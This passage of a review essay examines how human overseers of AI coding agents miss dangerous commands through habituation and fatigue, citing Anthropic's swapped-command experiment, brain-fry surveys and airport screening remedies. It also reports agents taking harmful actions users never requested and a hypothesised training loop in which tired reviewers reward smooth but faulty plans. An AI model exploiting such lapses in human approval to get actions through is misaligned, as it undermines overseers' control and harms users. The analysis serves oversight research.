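Habituation can be faster and more severe than this. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more frequently cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. But the size of such effects is uncertain. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) notes that a 2019 replication of a study on habituation to warnings did not reproduce the original result. The replication added a payment and changed the analysis, so the two studies may not be comparable. It is also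 possible that people notice more when they have a reason to.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code is the closest test so far of what happened to the developer who allowed the sixty-first command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 people who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved.

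Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so they added little protection beyond the automated check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked the same share throughout. Anthropic does not report how many testers fell into each group, but most of the dangerous commands must have come early, because the overall refusal rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%.

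A drop from 17% to 5% sounds like the main problem, but it accounts for few of the misses. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts in a session, and a dangerous command is equally likely to appear at any point. She catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the next 50. Over many such sessions, her overall rate is

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11%.

Out of 100 dangerous commands, she catches 11 and misses 89. If she stayed as careful as she was at the beginning, she would catch 17, preventing only 6 of the 89 misses. Longer sessions change this only a little. Over 300 prompts, she would catch 7 in 100, and removing her decline in care would prevent 10 of the 93 misses.

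The calculation uses 17% as her performance before any decline, which may be too low. If people stop noticing a prompt after seeing it two or three times, then testers in the "early" group had mostly stopped already, and those who used coding agents in their normal work may have stopped months before. A new user's first prompt might get far more attention. So repetition could have caused many of the 83 misses, but tiredness that builds up over a session could not.

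It is also unclear how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. If they assumed that the test environment was disposable, they might have approved commands they would refuse on their own computers. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or quicker to finish. Their expertise is uncertain too. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes calls them "paid developers". Expertise matters because a beginner might read a dangerous command with full attention and still not recognise the danger.

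Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default in its product, so it benefited from a low figure for people. That is no reason to doubt the count of 143, but the company chose the dangerous commands, the environment and the comparison, and the product announcement reporting the results leaves out much of the design. Willison, a programmer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, finds it easy to believe that constantly asking people for approval doesn't make them safe, but points out that the automated check would still have missed 11% of the commands.

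Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This suggests that people approve harmful commands outside the laboratory too. But flagged sessions are not typical, an AI model graded them, and some of the harmful actions may have run under a standing permission without anyone seeing a prompt. The 6.3% also excludes harmful commands that people refused, so it cannot be compared with the 13.6%.

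### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many of them click without reading. An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93%. But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. If 4 commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.6% of all commands, compared with 100% for someone who never looked.

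Some evidence suggests that most approval requests are safe. OpenAI ran an automated reviewer on requests that its own staff had approved while using its coding agent, Codex, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Boredom can't explain the reviewer's approvals, because software doesn't get bored. If its judgement is reasonably good, most of the staff's approvals were correct, whether or not anybody had read the requests.

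Users treat an agent's plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. Many of these users are presumably the same people who respond to the prompts, so they are able to say no. General tiredness should make them less critical of plans too. But the comparison is not a clean test, because plans come up less often and usually before the long run of prompts. People also have more reasons to reject a plan. A developer may reject one because she prefers a different database, but she has little to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder.

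The approval rate also leaves out users who no longer answer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This change happens over months, so fatigue that passes overnight cannot explain it. Experienced users may trust the agent more, or the agent may have improved.

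Developers' own accounts are more favorable than the experiment's results. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered the questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, mainly because the requests had become familiar. One developer objected that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". This complaint is about interruptions, which can annoy people even when they aren't mentally tired.

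Reading approval requests more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, uploading a file is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it ten steps earlier. Anthropic's testers faced a visibly dangerous command, so people may catch even fewer commands whose danger is harder to see.

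### Why testers caught less in longer sessions

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but several other explanations fit at least as well. People who had answered 50 prompts had usually been working for longer, and some were probably tired. But Anthropic sorted the results by number of earlier prompts, not hours of work, and does not report asking testers how they felt.

Habituation is the most obvious explanation, because it should depend on the number of prompts. The students in Vance's experiment became much less careful after about 70 warnings over three weeks, and Bravo-Lillo's results are similar in size to Anthropic's. Neither study gives a reason to think tiredness also contributed.

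The testers may also have sensibly decided to stop reading. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, a developer spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command she meets. That is worthwhile if the command would delete the only copy of some customer records, but not if it would delete a folder she could restore from a backup in ten minutes. Each harmless prompt also gives her more evidence that dangerous ones are rare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) similarly notes that, with experience, people who take advice from an algorithm may follow it more often when it is likely to be right and less often when it is wrong, in which case the change in their behaviour is an improvement.

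If developers were saving their attention in this way, they should check requests more carefully when more is at stake. Of Salerno's respondents, 77% say they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% say they do so when a request is unexpected. The experiment casts some doubt on this, because most testers approved the swapped command even early in a session, although it was the kind of request that should have stood out. But the testers had nothing to protect, so they had little reason to look for danger.

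People catch far more bad requests when these are common and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. They approved or refused each of its 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 60% of these 7 and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, and were too few for people to get tired or used to them. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered. An approval also did not always mean that someone had failed to notice a problem. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some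 may have welcomed the call.

Anthropic's result could also have occurred without any tester becoming less careful, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been different people from those who didn't. Suppose half the testers are careful and always catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and always catch 5%. Both groups see the dangerous commands that appear early, and together they catch 17% on average. But careful testers read slowly and may get through only 40 prompts before the session ends. Only hasty testers would then see the commands that appear after 50 prompts, and they would catch 5%. These rates match Anthropic's result exactly, even though each tester is equally careful from start to finish. Whether this happened depends on how the vendor decided when to swap the prompt, which Anthropic does not describe.

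Even if individual testers did change, Anthropic's figures don't show whether they became less able to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones or more reluctant to refuse commands, because the figures leave out refusals of harmless commands. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later, their sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at about 0.93. If they refused 3% throughout, it would have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.24. Lapses of attention and the rarity of dangerous commands could also account for some of the misses.

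Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI systems gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They describe approval fatigue as part of the problem. Anthropic's experiment does not support the claim about lasting damage. It tested each person in only one session, so it cannot show whether a tester who approved the command at the sixtieth prompt would have refused it the next morning.

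A better experiment could separate tiredness from repetition. Everyone would work with an agent for two hours and see the dangerous command at the same minute. By then, a randomly chosen half would have seen 10 prompts and the other half 60, with equally demanding work in between. If tiredness from the work causes people to miss the command, both groups should miss it about equally often. If repetition does, the group that saw 60 prompts should miss it more. Since everyone would see the command after the same amount of work, differences between fast and slow people could no longer be mistaken for a decline. Researchers could also add a version of the jolt test by showing some people the command in an unfamiliar format.

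## Mental fatigue from supervising AI

Mental fatigue may make people worse at supervising AI, but supervision may also cause the fatigue. An AI system that takes over the dull part of a job should leave a person less tired at the end of the day. But it can also write more in an hour than that person can check in an afternoon, and they remain responsible for all of it.

### The "brain fry" survey

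*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, asked AI users whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or a mental fog.

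Constant checking and correcting seemed to be the most taxing way to use AI. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight rated their mental fatigue 12% higher and their information overload 19% higher. People with up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, but those with four or more reported much lower productivity. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* quotes the researchers as placing the limit at three AI *agents* used at the same time. This is a different limit, because someone who uses a translator, a transcriber, a search tool and a chatbot is not supervising four agents. Both limits concern how productive people felt rather than how tired they were.

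The share reporting brain fry ranged from 5.6% in legal and compliance jobs to 25.9% in marketing, with software development at 17.8%. If the 12 job groups were about equal in size, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points, which makes the order in the middle of the list unreliable. People who reported brain fry said they made serious mistakes 39% more often than other AI users did.

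An extract from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* adds that people who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores, but not lower mental fatigue scores. This could happen if, for example, an accountant hands invoice entry to an AI system and spends the time on disputed bills instead. She may become less cynical about her job, which counts towards lower burnout, but need to concentrate more in every hour. The psychotherapist Amy Morin, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, thinks that easy, repetitive tasks give the brain a break. That would explain the result, but it is her opinion and the survey did not test it.

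### What a single survey can show

The survey shows that a noticeable minority of AI users recognise the experience. If the respondents were typical of workers at large companies, the 14% is accurate to within about two percentage points. But the question asked whether they had "ever" felt this fatigue, so the figure includes people who felt it only once. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what had caused their fatigue, and a manager who is exhausted after four meetings and two hours with a chatbot can only guess which was responsible. To judge whether 14% is high, one would need answers to the same question about meetings or email.

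The 12% is hard to interpret too, because a fatigue rating has no natural zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2.5 to 2.8 is a 12% increase. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 1.5 to 1.8, or 20%.

A one-time survey also cannot establish that oversight causes fatigue. Suppose AI has no effect on fatigue, and people in demanding jobs rate their fatigue at 3.0 while people in easier jobs rate theirs at 2.4. If 80% of heavy overseers have demanding jobs, compared with 30% of everyone else, heavy overseers will average 2.88 and everyone else 2.58, a difference of about 12%. Researchers can adjust for job demands only if the survey measured them. Fatigue may also lead people to report more oversight work, because checking the same report feels like more work to someone who is already tired.

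Other surveys have found patterns that are hard to explain as effects of AI use. In *Artificial Intelligence Use and Cognitive Resource Allocation*, people who rarely used AI for academic tasks rated the mental demand at 76.6, daily users at 61.2 and occasional users at 46.4. The groups may have had different work to do, which seems at least as likely as occasional use being ideal.

BCG's summary of *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* says that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, which is suitably cautious. But its notice about the article says that brain fry "can increase employee errors", which is a stronger claim than the data support. People reported their own errors, and those who felt foggy may have noticed or remembered more of them. BCG also concludes that fatigue depends more on how companies organise AI use than on how much people use it. This may be right, but it suits BCG's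 business, which includes selling advice on how to introduce AI.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. In a daily diary study, *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that frequent AI use during a workday was linked to more learning, and so to better performance at the end of the day, but also to information overload, and so to worse performance and poorer recovery. Researchers can use diaries to compare each employee's days with one another, so it matters less that some people have harder jobs. But employees may use AI most on their busiest days, which would have overloaded them anyway.

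Over longer periods, the results conflict. Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, surveyed Finnish workers three times over about a year, starting with 2,109 people. Those who used AI every day were no more exhausted than those who used it less. People who habitually compared themselves with others were more exhausted, and among them, AI use was associated with exhaustion. This might mean worrying about keeping up with colleagues is more draining than using the tools. The evidence is thin, because this association came from an exploratory analysis and was only just significant (p = 0.035).

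Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, found the opposite when they surveyed 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. People who used AI more at first had higher burnout a month later, even after accounting for their initial burnout. Burnout also predicted later AI use, which may be because worn-out employees hand over work they no longer have the energy to do. This second link disappeared in a further check, but burnout leading to AI use could still plausibly explain some of the survey results.

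These studies measured how often people used AI, not how much of its output they had to check. By that measure, someone who asks a chatbot for synonyms ten times a day is a heavier user than someone who spends every Tuesday checking an AI-written contract. Exhaustion and burnout also build up over months, so the studies offer little evidence of how a person feels after four hours of checking.

Checking AI's work might still affect recovery. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *When AI works, employees worry*, surveyed 642 hybrid workers twice, seven weeks apart. People who depended more on delegating work to AI thought about that work more after hours, for example whether it contained errors, and those who did so recovered less well. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may lie in bed wondering what it is doing to her database, and start the next day tired. But anxious people probably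 worry more about delegated work and also sleep worse, so it would take an experiment to confirm that delegation causes the worry and that the worry impairs recovery. Few such experiments exist so far. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, found 43 relevant studies, of which only three were randomised.

### Checking code and text

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured mental workload while people worked. Twenty computer science students read six short programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. They then answered four questions about each program without the chatbot. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly to the buzz when something else takes up their attention.

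The students responded 12.7% more slowly when they read with the chatbot than when they read alone, apparently because the chatbot gave them more to process. They did not rate the work as significantly harder, and they understood the programs equally well, averaging 3.22 correct answers after using the chatbot and 3.23 without it.

However, the programs were easy enough that students often answered all four questions correctly, so the chatbot might have helped with harder programs. With only 20 students, the study could also have missed a modest difference in how hard the work felt. And the statistical model assumed that the chatbot slowed every student by the same proportion, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

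A high workload is not the same as fatigue, and no student spent more than 15 minutes reading with the chatbot. The closest thing to evidence of fatigue was that students who had just used the chatbot responded 6.9% more slowly during the questions, which White and colleagues call a carry-over effect. But the program was still on the screen, and about a quarter of the students described letting the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code. They may have been slower because they were reading it properly for the first time.

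Experiments on judging text last longer, but their results are harder to attribute to fatigue. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether news items were fake and whether AI had written them. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy at detecting AI authorship stayed at about 56%. The paper suggests that judging content is more demanding, so fatigue affects it more.

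A simpler explanation is that tiredness reduced both skills by the same proportion, but the drop in spotting AI could have been too small to notice. If guessing gives 50%, people were about 21 points better than chance at spotting fake news but only 6 points better at spotting AI. Halving both advantages would lower accuracy to about 61% for fake news, close to what happened, and to 53% for AI authorship. People who quit early contributed only to the early responses, so the later figures may come from a different mix of people. The paper describes the trend as exploratory.

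*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". It attributes this to cognitive fatigue, but a growing preference for one answer suggests a change in response criterion, which could also come from boredom or from suspecting that most of the items were fake. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges who compared pairs of texts got neither better nor worse during a session, but their choices were close to an even split from the start, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

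### Where AI makes work less tiring

The best evidence that AI relieves strain comes from medicine, where "ambient scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes three randomised trials, which avoid this problem, and all three found some reduction in burnout or exhaustion. In one of them, doctors spent about 9.5% less time on notes but had to correct clinically significant errors made by the scribe.

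In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI tools, covering 2,885 professionals. AI scribes lowered ratings of effort by 1.29 standard deviations, a large effect, but this figure comes from only two studies. Three studies found lower work exhaustion on average, but Gong and colleagues estimated that it could rise in a new clinic. Most of the clinicians had also volunteered to try the scribes early. AI that reads scans or supports decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased workload, though the evidence was of very low certainty.

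The difference probably depends on how much work the AI removes and how much checking it adds. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a note, but only two to correct an AI scribe's draft about a conversation she has just had. The scribe saves her eight minutes. If another system marks suspicious areas on a scan that she must read in full anyway, considering the marks might add a minute to her work. This explanation is a guess, because none of the studies in Gong's review used a validated measure of the burden of checking.

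Even when AI saves people time, it may not leave them less tired. *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, a study of Chinese doctors, found no direct association between AI use and burnout. In interviews, doctors said they saved time on drafting but spent some of it verifying the output, and rarely used the rest to relax. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company in which AI similarly led employees to take on more work.

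*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. 83% said the agents reduced their workload, and 72% said the agents reduced the mental effort that tasks required. Yet half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and found at least five parts of supervising the agents very or extremely demanding. Both answers could be true if, for example, an agent replaces six hours of moderate effort with two hours of intense effort. How tired the developer is at the end of the day would then depend partly on how she spends the other four hours.

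### More agents for each person

She may well fill those hours by starting more agents. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) coined the term *supervisory engineering work* for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how developers increasingly do this for several agents at once, each on a different task.

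If 12 agents each need five minutes of a developer's attention every hour, they take up the whole hour. Automated tests can do some of the checking, but they can't determine whether an agent has understood what a customer wanted. If she had 24 agents doing work that requires this check, she would have to leave about half of it unchecked.

Developers already notice the strain of supervising AI. *ParallelPilot* began with a study of 14 people who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. They had to remember what each session was for and respond whenever one finished or got stuck. The researchers built a control panel to help and tested it with 16 developers. They concluded that making parallel sessions easier to monitor does not by itself make the agents' work easier to verify. This is evidence of high workload, but showing that it leaves people fatigued would require measurements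 over whole working days.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further with their claim that oversight degrades the overseer. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A good overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically, and understand the subject well enough to step in.
2. Agents produce more information than people can follow, and most approval requests are routine, so people fall back on shortcuts. For example, they assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.
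3. People who rely on shortcuts and let the agent do the work get less practice at gathering evidence, questioning claims and doing the task themselves.
4. Without practice, these abilities weaken, and beginners may never acquire them.
5. The longer people oversee agents in this way, the less able they are to oversee them.

The conclusion extends Bainbridge's point about operators who lose the skills they need in an emergency. The first two steps are well supported, at least for coding agents, but the evidence for the fourth is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "deskilling" and poorer critical thinking after sustained AI use, and a study in which people who wrote essays with an AI system showed less connectivity between brain regions. But we would expect less brain activity while a machine does part of the work. Showing that people had lost an ability would require testing them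 later without the machine.

Overseeing AI also differs from using it. A developer who lets agents write all her code loses practice at writing code, but she may spend more time reading code she did not write, which is much of what an overseer does. The employees in Shao's diary study also learned more when they used AI frequently. Oversight could therefore weaken some skills and strengthen others, depending on whether people examine the work or just approve it.

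The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" also covers both fatigue and skill loss, which develop on different timescales. Mitchell and colleagues do separate them in their recommendations, which are breaks for fatigue and regular unaided practice for skill loss. Suppose a developer who has supervised agents for a year misses a fault in the payment code on Friday afternoon. If she would have caught it on Monday morning, she was probably tired. If she would have missed it on Monday too, but caught it a year ago, she has lost skill, and a weekend off won't restore it. A study that only compared her first hour of work with her eighth would miss the skill loss, and one that tested her once a year, always in the morning, would miss the tiredness.

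### Adaptation and the proposed feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that reports of declining attention and judgement are accumulating, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

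The comparison with search engines shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. Reports of decline are weak evidence, since White's students did not notice that they were working harder, and people may be no better at noticing changes in their own judgement. The speed of change is the best of the three replies, because a developer who has learned where one agent tends to fail may find that its successor fails somewhere else. People can also adapt in ways that make oversight worse, as when developers turn off approval prompts. But faster progress could help if newer agents make fewer serious mistakes or explain their actions more clearly.

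Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make the AI systems themselves worse. Companies often train models on human feedback, and might treat an overseer's approval as a sign of good work. Suppose that rested overseers approve 90% of correct plans that are hard to read and 40% of faulty plans that are easy to read. Training on their approvals would favour the correct plans. If tired overseers skim and approve 60% of the correct plans and 80% of the faulty ones, training would favour the faulty plans. The next version of the agent would then write smoother explanations, without anyone at the company intending it, and overseers would be even less likely to look closely.

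Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and offer no case in which it has happened. They cite research showing that people prefer AI models that agree with them too readily, which gives the individual links some support. But the loop also assumes that tired people approve more, and the experiments in which sleepy people supervised a life-support system did not find that. If anything, those people checked the automated advice more often. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that companies are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. That would reduce tired overseers' influence on training, but it would also give alert overseers fewer chances to correct what a model learns.

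## Ways to reduce the effects of fatigue on oversight

Rest, feedback and fewer requests each address a different cause of poor oversight, so a company needs some idea of why its people miss problems before it chooses a remedy. Some of the most useful evidence comes from airports, where screeners search X-ray images of baggage for rare weapons and software records how often they spot test images.

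### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, after which screeners take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. The limit apparently comes from laboratory experiments like Mackworth's, not from research on baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested a longer limit at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20. The analysis covered those who completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group. These 41 screeners inspected 436,512 images.

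In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate stayed steady at a low or average pace and fell only when images came quickly. As the session went on, screeners also spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand. Buser and colleagues conclude that airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

However, screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The results for the last 20 minutes of the hour therefore come from days when screeners felt well enough to continue, which could hide a decline. The study is better evidence for letting people decide when to stop than for making everyone work a full hour.

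Pace also mattered in an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled. At a slower pace, the hit rate did not change. An airport could therefore schedule more breaks during the morning rush than in a quiet afternoon.

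*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) compared screeners who took breaks with screeners who didn't during a simulated hour of screening. Ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes made screeners less distressed but no better at finding threats, and the performance of those who worked without breaks did not decline. In another simulation, novices performed equally well with 5-minute breaks, 10-minute breaks, or breaks whenever they wanted them.

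Breaks sometimes improve performance, but the improvement may not last. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made people respond faster immediately afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared by the end of the session. The paper also cites an experiment in which longer breaks restored performance more but led to a steeper decline afterwards. An earlier study by the same team found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest.

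The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends that controllers take a break after every two hours of continuous work. But it cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half hour after a break. If that is typical, a controller who follows the recommendation would benefit for only a quarter of her working time.

Shorter, more frequent breaks might therefore be better. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* cites a review that found performance gains from pauses of under three minutes. The choice of break activity seems to matter less than one might hope. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* describes a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which nature images were not significantly more restorative than the comparison conditions. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* recommends breaks of 5 to 10 minutes with food, light exercise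 or mindfulness, but the support for this advice is weaker than it looks because some of it comes from ego-depletion experiments and the study of parole judges.

Breaks also take a lot of staff time. An airport needs 1.5 people to keep one X-ray machine running if screeners take a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and about 1.2 if they take it after every 60 minutes. Rotation takes less staff time because screeners do other useful work while away from the machine, and it should help most with boredom and passive fatigue. But these studies did not test rotation separately from rest.

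Rotation is harder for someone supervising AI agents. A screener can take over a machine in seconds, whereas a developer who takes over six running agents has to find out what each one is doing and why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest sharing long oversight jobs among several people, and having people alternate between working with AI and doing the same task without it. Alternating could give people a change and, unlike an ordinary break, also preserve their skills. But the unaided work takes longer, and the company has to be willing to pay for the extra time.

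### Telling people how well they are doing

People may not notice that their attention is slipping. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), by Robison, Flores and Rudd, describes three experiments on whether showing people their scores helps them stay attentive. Characters flashed on a screen about once a second, and students pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The task paused for 10 seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, some students saw a score based on their hits and false alarms in that block, and the others saw only a countdown.

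The first experiment lasted nine minutes and included 595 students. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores and hardly changed among those who saw them. Part of the difference came from an improvement right after the first score. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.50 standard deviations without scores and 0.27 with them. In the second experiment, which had 99 students and twice as many characters, the declines were 1.09 without scores and 0.40 with them.

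The third experiment found no benefit from feedback. Robison and colleagues gave 281 students scores throughout, for the first half only, or not at all, to test whether any benefit would outlast the feedback. Sensitivity declined about equally in all three groups, as did motivation.

The students in the third experiment attended Notre Dame, which is far more selective than the two universities the earlier volunteers came from. They scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on reasoning tests than the students in the first experiment. When Robison and colleagues combined the data from the first and third experiments, feedback helped the students with the lowest reasoning scores most and barely helped those with the highest. The researchers suggest that good reasoners already track their own performance. But good reasoners also performed better without feedback, so they may have had less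 room to improve.

This explanation is plausible but needs a new test, because the researchers came up with it after the third experiment had failed. The universities may also have differed in ways other than reasoning ability. For now, feedback looks worth trying, but it may not help skilled reviewers.

Feedback takes only a few seconds if the correct answers are known, as they were in these experiments. An overseer's employer usually doesn't know which faults she has missed. Some older experiments gave people made-up scores instead, which also improved performance. But an overseer who believed a made-up score of 95% might stop looking for the faults she was missing, so employers need real scores.

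### Planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that someone inserts into the work to test whether the reviewer notices it. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to mark the threat, and the system then reveals that it was a test. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, screeners in the group with longer sessions saw a planted threat in about one of every 46 images.

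Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes of planting threat images in X-ray scans of baggage. The planted images make threats more frequent, which should make screeners more willing to report them. They also give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and let airports measure each screener's hit rate. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

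Planting errors therefore targets the response criterion and lapses of attention more than fatigue itself. In theory, making signals less rare can greatly improve detection. If planted signals raised the share of signals from 1% to 10%, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would detect 46% of them instead of 10%. Her false alarms would also rise, from about 0.05% of harmless events to 1.8%. But this assumes that she treats planted signals exactly like real ones.

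Screeners may sometimes recognize planted threats as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted threats from their own airport. After correcting for the extra missed threats in their sample, they estimated that 34% of images with planted threats contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of threats planted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those planted in bags. Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted threats on average, but they may find fewer real ones if they have learned to spot the flaws. The study did not compare screening with and without planted threats, so it does not show how much the method helps.

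Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining, but they do not test the idea. A rule that reacts to every miss would often flag people who are not tired, because a rested reviewer who catches 88% of planted errors still misses about one in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 88% in the morning to 78% in the afternoon, a company would need about 220 planted errors at each time of day. The screeners with longer sessions saw an average of 287 in four months. Planted errors could therefore show that a team gets worse in the afternoon, or that one person misses nearly everything, but not that a particular reviewer is tired today.

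Realistic errors are also harder to create for AI output than for baggage. A convincing fault in a program has to fit the surrounding code, and someone has to make sure it never reaches customers if the reviewer approves it. The airport in Buser's study rescreened every bag whose image contained a planted threat. For permission prompts, the company can change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its experiment, so that approving the dangerous command does nothing.

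Testing reviewers with planted errors also harms privacy and trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge staff, as employers at airports already do. A reviewer whose job depends on catching planted errors has a reason to learn what they look like, and may pay less attention to faults that don't resemble them.

### Fewer and weightier requests

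Reviewers might do better if they had less to review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then present all the changes together. This is meant to reduce habituation and interruptions, since the developer moving a database would answer one request instead of sixty. She could also see how the changes fit together, which is difficult when they arrive one command at a time.

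But grouped review can come too late to prevent harm, so it is safest when the agent works on a copy or when the developer can undo every change. Even then, a dangerous change may be hard to spot among forty harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend requiring separate approval for consequential actions and setting limits in advance on what an agent may do alone.

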